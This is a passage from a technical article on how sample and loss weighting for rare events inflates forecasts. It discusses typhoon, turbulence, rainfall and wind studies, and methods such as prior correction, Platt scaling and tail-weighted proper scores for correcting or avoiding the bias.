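With full weights, the predictions look perfect when cases are sorted by outcome, but they are twice as far from the average as they should be. Their mean squared error is no better than if every prediction were the average. With square-root weights, the predictions seem too close to the average when cases are sorted by outcome, although the high ones are already too high.

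A test can emphasize extremes without rewarding exaggeration. *Evaluation of point forecasts for extreme events using consistent scoring functions* (2021) splits squared error into two parts at a chosen threshold, and the true mean minimizes the expected value of each part. With a threshold of 20 mm in the rain example, the upper part penalizes both missed heavy days and predictions above 20 mm on light days. Its expected value is 45 for the correct mean of 4.4 mm and about 295 for the inflated prediction of 26.6 mm. Averaging the ordinary squared error over heavy days alone would reverse the ranking, with 2,079 for the correct mean and 547 for the inflated prediction.

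### Estimating the strength of typhoons

In *Digital Typhoon Dataset V3*, Kitamoto, Le Louarn and colleagues (2026) tested several strengths of weighting on the same task. They trained ResNet-18, a standard image network, to estimate a typhoon's central pressure from a satellite image. Stronger typhoons have lower pressure. The western Pacific data contain 202,986 images from 1978 to 2025, and fewer than 1% are of typhoons with a central pressure below 920 hectopascals (hPa).

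Kitamoto and colleagues first trained networks without weights, holding out a different pair of consecutive seasons each time. When storms were sorted by true pressure, the networks underestimated the intensity of strong typhoons and overestimated that of weak ones. The average error exceeded 10 hPa for the most extreme storms. They point out that minimizing squared error can produce this pattern whenever an image does not fully determine the pressure, so the pattern alone does not indicate a defect.

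For the weighted networks, they divided the pressure range into bins of 10 hPa and based each image's weight on f, the frequency of its bin. They held out the 2024 and 2025 seasons and averaged five training runs per setting. The third column of the table lists the nominal exponent, obtained by multiplying the sampling and loss weights.

| Sampling weight | Loss weight | Exponent of the effective weight | Root-mean-square error |
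|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0 | 6.56 hPa |
| 1/f^0.25 | 1/f^0.25 | 0.5 | 7.04 hPa |
| None | 1/f | 1 | 8.42 hPa |
| 1/f | 1/f | 2 | 8.59 hPa |

The error over all images rose by 7% at an exponent of 0.5, by 28% at 1 (full inverse-frequency weighting) and by 31% at 2. Doubling the exponent from 1 to 2 therefore added little further error.

The exponents are only nominal, because in the two settings that weighted both the sampling and the loss, the weights also changed during training. After each pass over the data, every bin's weight became

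0.8 × old weight + 0.2 × initial weight × (training error in the bin / average error over all bins)

If the errors stabilize, each weight approaches its initial value times the bin's relative error. Because the same weight is used in both the sampling and the loss, a bin with twice the average error ends up with four times its nominal effective weight. The formula for the loss-only setting doesn't include this update, so the last two rows of the table differ in the update as well as the sampling.

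Heavier weights reduced the underestimation of strong typhoons but did not eliminate it. The loss-only setting had a smaller bias than the setting with an exponent of 2, particularly below 940 hPa. The weighted mean predicts the opposite. In the signal-and-noise example, an exponent of 1 eliminates the shortfall, and an exponent of 2 pushes predictions toward the ends of the training range.

Memorization probably explains much of the discrepancy. When Kitamoto and colleagues retrained the unweighted network on a corrected version of the data, its error was 1.3 hPa on the training images and about 6.5 hPa on new ones. As in Byrd and Lipton's experiments, little training error remains for the weights to scale. Weighted sampling also repeats the rare images. With 1/f sampling, each occupied bin supplies at least a twentieth of the draws. Each image below 920 hPa would then be drawn, on average,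 at least 5 times per pass, or 250 times over the 50 passes of training.

In the loss-only setting, noisy gradients could explain part of the higher overall error, because at least 85% of the batches of 16 contain no typhoon below 920 hPa.

The results show that a large nominal weight does not guarantee overprediction, but they don't rule it out in the weighted networks. Kitamoto and colleagues sorted the errors only by true pressure, and a model can underestimate the most intense storms on average even when its own most extreme predictions are too strong. Comparing the average predicted and true pressures for all images with a predicted pressure below 920 hPa would settle the question.

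There is also little evidence on the strongest storms. If they are as common in the held-out seasons as usual, fewer than about 100 of the 10,030 test images fall below 920 hPa, and many of those show the same few typhoons. The published error curve for the unweighted networks comes from a different set of held-out seasons, so comparing against it shows only roughly how much the weights helped.

### Overprediction in turbulent flows

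Rudy and Sapsis (2021), in *Output-weighted and relative entropy loss functions for deep learning precursors*, found much clearer overprediction. They trained recurrent networks, which process a sequence of measurements, to predict sudden bursts in two simulated fluids. The networks predicted either how fast a turbulent flow loses energy or the drag on a square cylinder from 40 pressure readings on its surface. They trained 20 networks for each combination of loss function and lead time.

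Networks trained on plain squared error predicted when bursts would occur but underestimated their size. Weighting each squared error by the inverse density of the outcome reduced the error on rare events but produced many false alarms. In the first flow, the distribution of predictions from weighted training matched reality about as well as the alternatives at the shortest lead time, but had too many large values at longer lead times. This difference is expected from a weighted mean, whose bias grows as the outcome becomes harder to predict. Rudy and Sapsis stopped training early to avoid memorization, and stopping early would help preserve the effect of the weights.

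To reduce false alarms, they added a second term to the weight. If p is the density of outcomes in the training data, y the outcome and m the prediction, the new weight is

1 / p(y) + p(y) / p(m)

The second term is large when the model predicts a rare value and a common one occurs. Models trained with this "adjusted" loss usually matched the upper tail better than those trained with inverse-density weighting alone.

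However, matching the distribution of outcomes is a questionable goal for a model that predicts means. In the signal-and-noise example, 1.7% of outcomes exceed 3, but only 0.13% of perfect predictions do, so a model can match the outcomes' tail only by making some predictions too high. The plain networks' thin tails therefore don't prove that their predictions were too low, although inverse-density weighting clearly produced extreme predictions more often than extreme outcomes occurred.

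Rudy and Sapsis also tested how well the networks identified extreme events. The specialized losses did better when predictions and outcomes had the same cutoff, but when the cutoffs could differ, plain squared error was best at separating extreme events from calm periods in nearly all the cylinder tests. As with classifiers, much of the apparent benefit of weighting came from moving predictions across a fixed cutoff.

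### Rainfall

Weights on rainfall have had more varied effects. Steininger and colleagues call their weighted loss DenseLoss. It rescales the density of each outcome to a number p′ between 0 for the rarest value and 1 for the most common, and sets the weight to

max(1 − α × p′, a tiny positive number)

before dividing by the average weight. The setting α controls the strength. At α = 0 all weights are equal, and at α = 1 the weight of the most common value falls almost to zero.

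On four artificial data sets, weighting with α = 1 lowered the root-mean-square error in the rarest fifth of the outcome range by 1.2 to 7.0 and raised it in the most common fifth by 1.1 to 1.7. The outcomes are an exact function of the inputs, so the weighted and unweighted losses have the same ideal solution. The trade-off must therefore come from the limits of small networks trained on 600 observations rather than from the bias in the weighted mean.

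They then applied DenseLoss to a network that converts coarse maps of daily rainfall in the United States into finer ones. For every α of 0.8 or more, the error fell significantly, by up to about 8%, in all five parts of the rainfall range, including the most common one. Inflating every prediction would have increased the error on dry days, so the weights seem to have helped the network find a better solution. Steininger and colleagues suggest that this network was large enough to learn both common and rare values well. They sorted the errors by true rainfall and did not report whether the predictions were too high or too low on average, so the network may still have overpredicted somewhat on days when rainfall was uncertain.

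Hess and Boers (2022), in *Deep Learning for Improving Numerical Weather Prediction of Heavy Rainfall*, trained a neural network to correct three-hourly rainfall forecasts from a European weather model, using satellite measurements as the truth. They weighted the squared error by a factor that grows exponentially with the observed rainfall, up to a cap. In the final version, the heaviest rain counts about 143 times as much as no rain. Training on this weighted error alone produced large biases, and adding a second loss term removed them. The second term compares the average, spread and spatial pattern of the predicted and observed rain, without extra weight on heavy rain. It received about 84% of the weight in the combined loss, before allowing for the different scales of the two terms.

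The table compares forecasts of rain above the 95th percentile of wet periods. The last column is the number of forecast events divided by the number of observed events, and follows approximately from the other two columns.

| Method | Share of events forecast | Share of forecasts that were false alarms | Forecast events per observed event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original weather model | 4.1% | 77.8% | 0.18 |
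| Network, squared error | 6.6% | 56.7% | 0.15 |
| Network, pattern term only | 11.5% | 62.2% | 0.30 |
| Network, weighted error and pattern term | 13.9% | 67.3% | 0.43 |
| Statistical correction of the rainfall distribution | 16.3% | 84.0% | 1.02 |

Adding the weighted error increased both detections and false alarms, but the network still forecast fewer than half as many heavy events as occurred. A model can therefore produce more false alarms without predicting the event too often. The statistical correction forecast almost exactly the right number of events, but five out of six of those forecasts were wrong.

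### A cap of three

HRRRCast uses much smaller weights than some systems for forecasting the next few hours, which use weights of up to 800 according to *Towards operational data-driven regional weather forecasting*. HRRRCast's weight rises smoothly from 1 to 3 as rainfall or radar reflectivity, a measure of storm intensity, goes from about 4 to 10 standard deviations above average. All other variables keep an ordinary squared error. In the rain example, a weight of 3 raises the prediction from 4.4 mm to 8.5 mm, and a weight of 800 raises it to 48.9 mm.

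The developers chose the cap by training versions of the model on a coarser grid and scoring each by how well its share of grid points above a threshold matched observations within small neighborhoods. Caps of 3 and 5 both improved on the unweighted version. A cap of 3 was generally better for reflectivity, and the two caps differed little for rainfall. After 18 hours, the distribution of predicted reflectivity was also much further from the reference with a cap of 5 than with a cap of 3. An earlier weighting function without a cap led to unrealistically intense rain and storms.

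These tests suggest that the harm grows faster than the benefit once weights exceed a moderate level. They don't show how much overprediction remains at a cap of 3, because the developers report no false-alarm rate or ratio of forecast to observed events for the weighted and unweighted versions.

The finished system's rainfall forecasts offer some indirect evidence. From late July to early October 2026, its three-hour rainfall totals were too low on average. But when it gave its highest probabilities of at least 25.4 mm in three hours, that much rain fell only about 39% of the time, less often than forecast. A model can therefore predict too little rain overall and still be overconfident about heavy rain. The weights may have contributed to this overconfidence, but so may the ensemble, the set of parallel forecasts from which the system calculates probabilities. Its members were too similar,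 which makes probabilities too extreme even without weighting.

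## Correcting or avoiding the inflated tail

If a model follows the odds rule exactly, one subtraction corrects it. Weighting multiplies the true odds by the effective weight w, which adds log w to the log-odds, so

corrected log-odds = predicted log-odds − log w

Prior correction is a formula that removes the effect of a known change in event frequency. It needs no extra data and leaves the order of the cases unchanged.

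With a weight of 20 on the tail, the constant model forecasts 51%, or a log-odds of 0.05. Subtracting log 20, or 3.00, gives −2.94, the log-odds of the true 5% rate.

The weight in the formula has to be the effective weight. Someone who reads the loss code and overlooks the weighted sampling will undo only one of the two factors:

| Sampling weight | Loss weight | Raw forecast | One weight undone | Both undone |
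|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.47 | 4.47 | 51% | 19% | 5% |
| 20 | 20 | 95% | 51% | 5% |

For undersampling, Dal Pozzolo, Caelen and Bontempi (2015), in *When is undersampling effective in unbalanced classification tasks?*, derive the correction from Bayes' rule. If β is the probability of keeping an ordinary observation and pₛ is the forecast of the model trained on the reduced data, then

p = β × pₛ / (β × pₛ − pₛ + 1)

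This is the same subtraction with w = 1/β. Balancing the running example means keeping one ordinary observation in 19, and the formula then turns a forecast of 50% into 5% and one of 90% into 32%. The derivation assumes that the chance of keeping an observation depends only on its class, which is false if the ordinary days that look least like floods are more likely to be discarded.

Menon, Jayasumana and colleagues (2020), in *Long-Tail Learning via Logit Adjustment*, extend the idea to many classes, but in the opposite direction. They want high accuracy when every class counts equally, so they take a network trained at natural frequencies and lower the scores of common classes:

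adjusted score of class j = score of class j − τ × log πⱼ

Here πⱼ is the class's share of the training data, and τ is 1 in theory. The adjustment can also go into the training loss, which with τ = 1 produces the Balanced Softmax of Ren and colleagues. A network trained this way still gives the natural probabilities if the class counts stay in the formula when forecasting.

Menon and colleagues warn against adjusting both in the loss and after training, because the second adjustment would distort probabilities that are already balanced. *How Re-sampling Helps for Long-Tail Learning?* (2023) tested a similar double correction, class-balanced sampling plus logit adjustment, on the long-tailed 100-class images. Accuracy was 45.8% with sampling alone, 47.2% with logit adjustment alone and 45.0% with both. Adding sampling to logit adjustment raised accuracy on the rarest classes from 26.1% to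 31.4% but lowered it on the common ones from 62.4% to 48.7%.

### When the formula fails

Prior correction undoes only a change in class frequency, so it fails for models trained with SMOTE, which also adds artificial examples. On the adult data in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, it raised a SMOTE-trained model's calibration error from 0.035 to 0.082. *Challenges in the calibration of tree-based models for imbalanced classification* also finds the undersampling formula unsuitable for random forests, even though undersampling creates no artificial examples.

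The formula also overcorrects when the class weights have only partly shifted the network's predictions, as with the network whose forecast of 16% became 1%. *Prior2Posterior* (2024) replaces the nominal class frequencies with the average probability that the trained network gives each class. It then multiplies each class's predicted probability by the desired frequency divided by that average. This raised accuracy by 0.2 to 1.7 percentage points in all 12 of the paper's comparisons on two large image collections.

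When recovering natural probabilities, it matters which inputs the model's forecasts are averaged over. Suppose a model that should forecast 2% and 32% instead forecasts 29% and 90%. Its average forecast on natural data is 35%, and one correction based on that average divides the odds by about 10 instead of the required 20, leaving forecasts of 3.8% and 48%. Estimating the actual shift by fitting a constant to the log-odds on held-out data avoids this problem.

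With input-dependent weights, the model's forecasts may need no correction. If a flexible model correctly forecasts a 40% chance of an extreme outcome after an extreme state, subtracting log 20 from the log-odds would lower that forecast to 3.2%.

### Learning the correction from data

Recalibration fits a correction by comparing forecasts with outcomes in data not used in training. Events in those data must occur at their natural frequencies. Intharah and colleagues estimate that 37% of SMOTE applications resample the whole data set before splitting it. Recalibrating on a sample from such a data set would fit the model to the inflated frequency again.

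Platt scaling fits a logistic regression with the model's forecast as its only input:

corrected log-odds = a + b × forecast

Phelps, Lizotte and Woolford (2024), in *Using Platt's scaling for calibration after undersampling*, prove that this version cannot repair a model that has learned the undersampled data perfectly. The true log-odds are then the predicted log-odds plus log β, which is a straight line in the predicted log-odds but a curve in the predicted probability. Using the log-odds as the input solves the problem:

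corrected log-odds = a + b × predicted log-odds

Prior correction is the special case with a = −log w and b = 1. If weighting raised the network's log-odds by less than log w, the fitted a will be closer to zero. If its forecasts are too extreme, the fitted b will be below 1, which makes them less extreme.

Isotonic regression assumes only that the corrected probability never falls as the forecast rises. It sorts the cases by forecast and merges neighboring groups whenever the group with the higher forecasts has the lower observed frequency. The observed frequency in each final group becomes its corrected probability, so the correction curve is a series of steps.

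Phelps and colleagues compared the methods in simulations where they knew every true probability. In the setting below, events made up about 2.1% of cases and the calibration sample had 100,000 observations. The "smooth curve" method replaces the straight line of Platt scaling with a flexible curve. The figures are root-mean-square errors in percentage points.

| Correction | Perfect model | Forecasts too close to 50% | Forecasts too extreme | Random errors |
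|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undersampling formula | 0.00 | 1.30 | 5.69 | 0.54 |
| Platt scaling on probabilities | 0.31 | 0.02 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| Platt scaling on log-odds | 0.02 | 0.11 | 0.31 | 0.51 |
| Smooth curve on log-odds | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.51 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.64 |

The formula is exact for a perfect model but is the worst choice when forecasts are too extreme, as memorization usually makes them. Platt scaling on probabilities does best when forecasts are too close to 50%, because the simulated distortion has exactly the shape that Platt scaling assumes. Isotonic regression uses only the order of the cases, so it gives identical corrections to the first three models, which rank the cases identically. No method removes much of the random error in the last column.

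They also tested a small neural network, with one hidden layer of 10 units, that predicts forest type. About 7% of the 38,500 observations were positive, and the network was trained with early stopping on data that kept only a tenth of the negatives. The total negative log-likelihood on the test data was 493 with Platt scaling on log-odds, 500 with the formula, 519 with isotonic regression and 523 with Platt scaling on probabilities. The formula came close to the best result, as one would expect if a small, early-stopped network had learned most of the shift.

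### Correcting a whole distribution

A forecast density needs a correction at every value, not only at one threshold. Dumitrescu and colleagues do this with a method that Dey and colleagues published in 2021. As a simple example of how it works, suppose the forecast gives the tail (all values above some limit) a probability of 51.3% when the true probability is 5%, but the density has the right shape on each side of the limit.

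1. For each calibration observation, the method finds where the outcome falls in its forecast distribution, as the forecast probability of a value no higher than the one observed. If the forecasts are calibrated, these positions are spread evenly from 0 to 1. In the example, ordinary outcomes all have positions below 0.487, so 95% of the positions lie in the lowest 48.7% of the range.
2. For each threshold on a grid between 0 and 1, a separate classifier learns to predict from the inputs whether the position is at or below that threshold. At 0.487 it should give a probability of 95%. The classifiers are boosted decision trees, built with the program XGBoost.
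3. Because each classifier learns separately, the estimated probability can fall as the threshold rises, which is impossible for a cumulative probability. The method therefore fits a smooth curve that never decreases.
4. The slope of that curve at a value's position becomes the factor that multiplies the forecast density there. In the example, the slope is 0.95 / 0.487 = 1.95 below the limit and 0.05 / 0.513 = 0.0975 above it, so the tail's probability returns to 5%. A final rescaling makes the density integrate to 1.

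The classifiers use the inputs, so the correction can differ between calm and extreme states. This matters when a model overpredicts in some states and underpredicts in others, because a single curve for all cases could not fix both errors.

This flexibility needs a lot of data. In the calibration sample of 1,000 simulated observations, about 10 outcomes have positions above 0.99 if the forecasts are already calibrated. If 5% of the starting prices are extreme, about 50 observations start from an extreme price, and on average only 0.5 observations belong to both groups. The correction to the far tail after an extreme price therefore comes almost entirely from other kinds of cases.

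Dumitrescu and colleagues could simulate a larger calibration sample, though this would take more computing time. But the sample comes from the fitted price process, so recalibration can only bring the network's probabilities closer to those of that process. If the process overstates the probability of bubbles, the recalibrated forecasts will too.

### How many tail events recalibration needs

People who work with observed data can't simulate more of it, and each tail event they set aside for calibration is one fewer for training. A calibration sample of 2,000 from the running example contains about 100 tail events, 64 in the high-risk group and 36 in the low-risk group. The observed tail frequencies would have standard errors of about 3.3 percentage points in the high-risk group, where the rate is 32%, and 0.33 points in the low-risk group, where it is 2%. That is precise enough to fit the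 one or two parameters in Platt scaling, but the sample provides little information about finer differences in risk. An event with a probability of 1 in 2,000 would be expected to occur only once in the sample, which is too little data for any recalibration method to estimate its probability well.

Kull, Silva Filho and Flach (2017), in *Beta calibration*, note that isotonic regression is prone to overfitting on smaller data sets. In simulations by Phelps and colleagues with a perfect model, an average risk of 0.22% and about 220 events for calibration, the typical error was 0.08 percentage points for isotonic regression, 0.045 for the smooth curve on log-odds and 0.018 for Platt scaling on log-odds. With ten times as much data, the smooth curve did as well as Platt scaling, while isotonic regression still had an error of 0.04 percentage points. Isotonic regression can also give a group without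 events a probability of exactly zero, which makes the log-likelihood loss infinite if an event then occurs.

Platt scaling on log-odds seems the sensible default for most rare-event models. The more flexible curves are worth trying once the calibration sample has a thousand or more events. If the sample has only a handful, the formula may be the best available choice, provided that the weights depended on the outcome and the network did not memorize its data.

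### Whether recalibration is enough

Studies disagree on how completely recalibration repairs a model. Carriero and colleagues found that it could not always correct the overestimated risks of models trained on balanced data. *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* concludes that one recalibration step is enough. In its tests on five data sets and two kinds of tree model, Platt scaling cut the average calibration error after SMOTE from 0.061 to 0.021, and isotonic regression cut it to 0.025. Both errors are lower than the 0.052 for models trained without resampling.

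Those averages give only limited support for recalibrating after SMOTE. On the adult data, Platt scaling lowered the error only from 0.024 to 0.023. The study also did not recalibrate the models trained without resampling, so it can't show that SMOTE followed by recalibration is better than recalibration alone. Its gradient-boosting models were poorly calibrated even without resampling, with an average error of 0.082, so some of the improvement probably came from fixing a problem that SMOTE had not caused.

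Recalibration also reduces ranking performance by more than the headline figure. The paper reports that AUC fell by 0.002, from 0.850 for the models without resampling to 0.848 for the recalibrated SMOTE models. But the SMOTE models had an AUC of 0.867 before recalibration, so recalibration lowered it by 0.019 and erased all of SMOTE's ranking gain, partly because the procedure reserved 30% of the training data for calibration.

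The two findings are compatible because recalibration gives every case with the same raw forecast the same corrected forecast. If undersampling left a model with 25 events and it learned a poor ranking from them, recalibration can bring its average forecasts into line with observed event rates but cannot recover distinctions that the model never learned. Recalibrating on small samples, which are common in medicine, also adds error.

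### Scores that stress the tail and stay proper

Some losses emphasize extremes without moving the best forecast away from the truth. The threshold-weighted CRPS, which Gneiting and Ranjan introduced, is

twCRPS = the integral over all thresholds z of w(z) × (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})²

where F(z) is the forecast probability of a value no higher than z, and 1{y ≤ z} is 1 if the outcome y was no higher than z and 0 otherwise. The weight depends on the threshold z and not on the outcome y. A calm day therefore counts at the high thresholds too, and a forecast that gave a storm a high probability on that day pays for it. At each threshold the squared term is a Brier score, which is proper, and adding proper scores with fixed positive weights keeps them proper.

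The censored likelihood score does the same for log-likelihood. With a weight of 1 above a threshold t and 0 below it, the loss is

- minus the logarithm of the forecast density at y, if y is at or above t
- minus the logarithm of the forecast probability of staying below t, if y is below t

An observation's exact value matters only in the tail, but every ordinary observation still pulls the tail's probability down. The table compares the expected loss under this score with that under a plain outcome weight, for an event with a 5% probability. It leaves out the shape of the density within the tail, which is the same for both forecasts.

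| Loss | Forecast of 5% | Forecast of 51% |
|---|---|---|
| Plain weight of 20 on tail outcomes | 3.04 | 1.35 |
| Censored likelihood | 0.20 | 0.72 |

The plain weight rewards the inflated forecast, and the censored likelihood penalizes it.

With a weight of zero below t, neither score constrains how the forecast divides its probability among ordinary values, so training can end at many different solutions. Wessel and colleagues therefore add the tail score to the ordinary one:

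loss = CRPS + γ × twCRPS

This equals a threshold-weighted CRPS with a weight of 1 below t and 1 + γ above it. Like the ordinary CRPS, it has the true distribution as its unique best forecast.

If the model can represent the truth and has enough data, the extra term makes no difference to the final forecast. When the model has to compromise, the term can improve forecasts in the tail but make them less accurate elsewhere. Wessel and colleagues illustrate this by mixing two imperfect forecasts, one calibrated overall but not in the tail, the other calibrated in the tail but not overall. When they fitted the mixture using ordinary log-likelihood, the first forecast received 72% of the weight, and the result was calibrated neither overall nor in the tail. As they increased the emphasis on the tail, the second forecast's share rose to 100%.

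### Wind speeds in the United Kingdom

In *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* (2025), Wessel and colleagues tested the combined loss on wind forecasts three days ahead at 124 British stations. They trained on data from April 2019 to December 2020 and tested on the following 15 months. About 2.5% of the training observations exceeded their threshold of 12.5 meters per second.

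Their measure of tail calibration checks whether the wind exceeds the threshold as often as forecast and whether the speeds above it are distributed as forecast. They also tried adding this measure to the loss as a penalty. A model that forecasts the true distribution incurs no penalty, so the penalty doesn't change the ideal solution either.

The table shows the percentage improvement over training on the CRPS alone, with γ = 5. Negative figures indicate worse performance. For the two neural models, the figures compare averages over 100 trained networks.

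| Model | Added term | CRPS | Overall calibration | Tail calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear formula | twCRPS | −0.1 | −14 | 45 |
| Linear formula | Tail penalty | −4.8 | −187 | 65 |
| Neural network with a fixed type of distribution | twCRPS | −0.1 | 10 | 49 |
| Neural network with a fixed type of distribution | Tail penalty | −0.1 | −16 | 2 |
| Generative neural network | twCRPS | −0.2 | 1 | 49 |
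| Generative neural network | Tail penalty | −1.0 | −42 | 57 |

The threshold-weighted score nearly halved the tail miscalibration of all three models and barely changed the ordinary CRPS. Only the linear model became less calibrated overall. The direct penalty produced the largest tail gains for two of the models but worsened overall performance much more. The 187% deterioration in the linear model's overall calibration partly reflects how well calibrated that model was to begin with, and the absolute change was smaller than the 65% gain in the tail.

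The proper score reduced the error in the linear model, whose tail had been too light, without rewarding false alarms as an outcome weight does. However, the threshold-weighted CRPS improved by only 0.1 to 0.4%.

Tail calibration also varied greatly between training runs. The 100 networks of each kind had nearly the same CRPS, but among those with a fixed type of distribution, some were reasonably calibrated in the tail and others were badly wrong. Choosing the run with the best CRPS would not have identified the better-calibrated networks. The added terms reduced this variation and helped the worst networks most, but they could make an already well-calibrated network slightly worse. It therefore makes sense to check tail calibration first and add a tail term only if the check fails. Wessel and colleagues had too little data to test much higher thresholds, so the results may not extend to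 winds that occur once in several years.

### Leaving the probabilities alone

The simplest way to avoid an inflated tail is to train without weights and move the decision threshold. For a yes-or-no alarm, the cutoff is chosen based on how harmful misses and false alarms are. With many classes, logit adjustment after training serves the same purpose. The system keeps the probabilities from unweighted training and adjusts the scores only when it picks a class.

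Menon and colleagues found that applying the adjustment after training captures most of the benefit of building it into the loss. On four long-tailed image collections, the first method lowered the average error across classes by 3.4 to 4.7 percentage points, and the second by 4.2 to 5.5. On the 10-class images, a better choice of τ cut the error by another 3.5 points. The theoretical value of τ = 1 applies only if the network's probabilities are accurate, so Menon and colleagues suggest calibrating the network first or tuning τ.

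Intharah and colleagues reach a similar view from the literature on tabular data. They argue that any new oversampling method should have to beat class weights and a tuned threshold with a strong learner, and that its developers should report calibration.

Dal Pozzolo and colleagues give a reason to rebalance and then correct the probabilities. Balancing the running example moves true probabilities of 1% and 2% to 16% and 28%, which widens the gap between them. If the model's estimation errors grow less than the gap does, it will confuse the two cases less often. In a simulation with 5% rare cases and 1,000 training observations, their condition for an improvement held for 89% of the test points. The rank correlation between estimated and true probabilities on those points rose from 0.30 to 0.75. But their theory assumes that errors are equally large for the two cases on the probability scale.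 Rebalancing doesn't give this advantage to a model that works in log-odds, because it moves all the log-odds by the same amount and leaves the gaps between them unchanged. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues found no gain in ranking for logistic regression.

If the problem is that many batches contain no tail events, importance sampling supplies them without changing the objective, so the forecasts need no correction afterwards. The program should divide the batch loss by a constant. Dividing by the sum of the batch's loss weights instead raises the tail's share of the expected gradient from the intended 5% to about 5.3% in batches of 32 and to 51% at batch size one.
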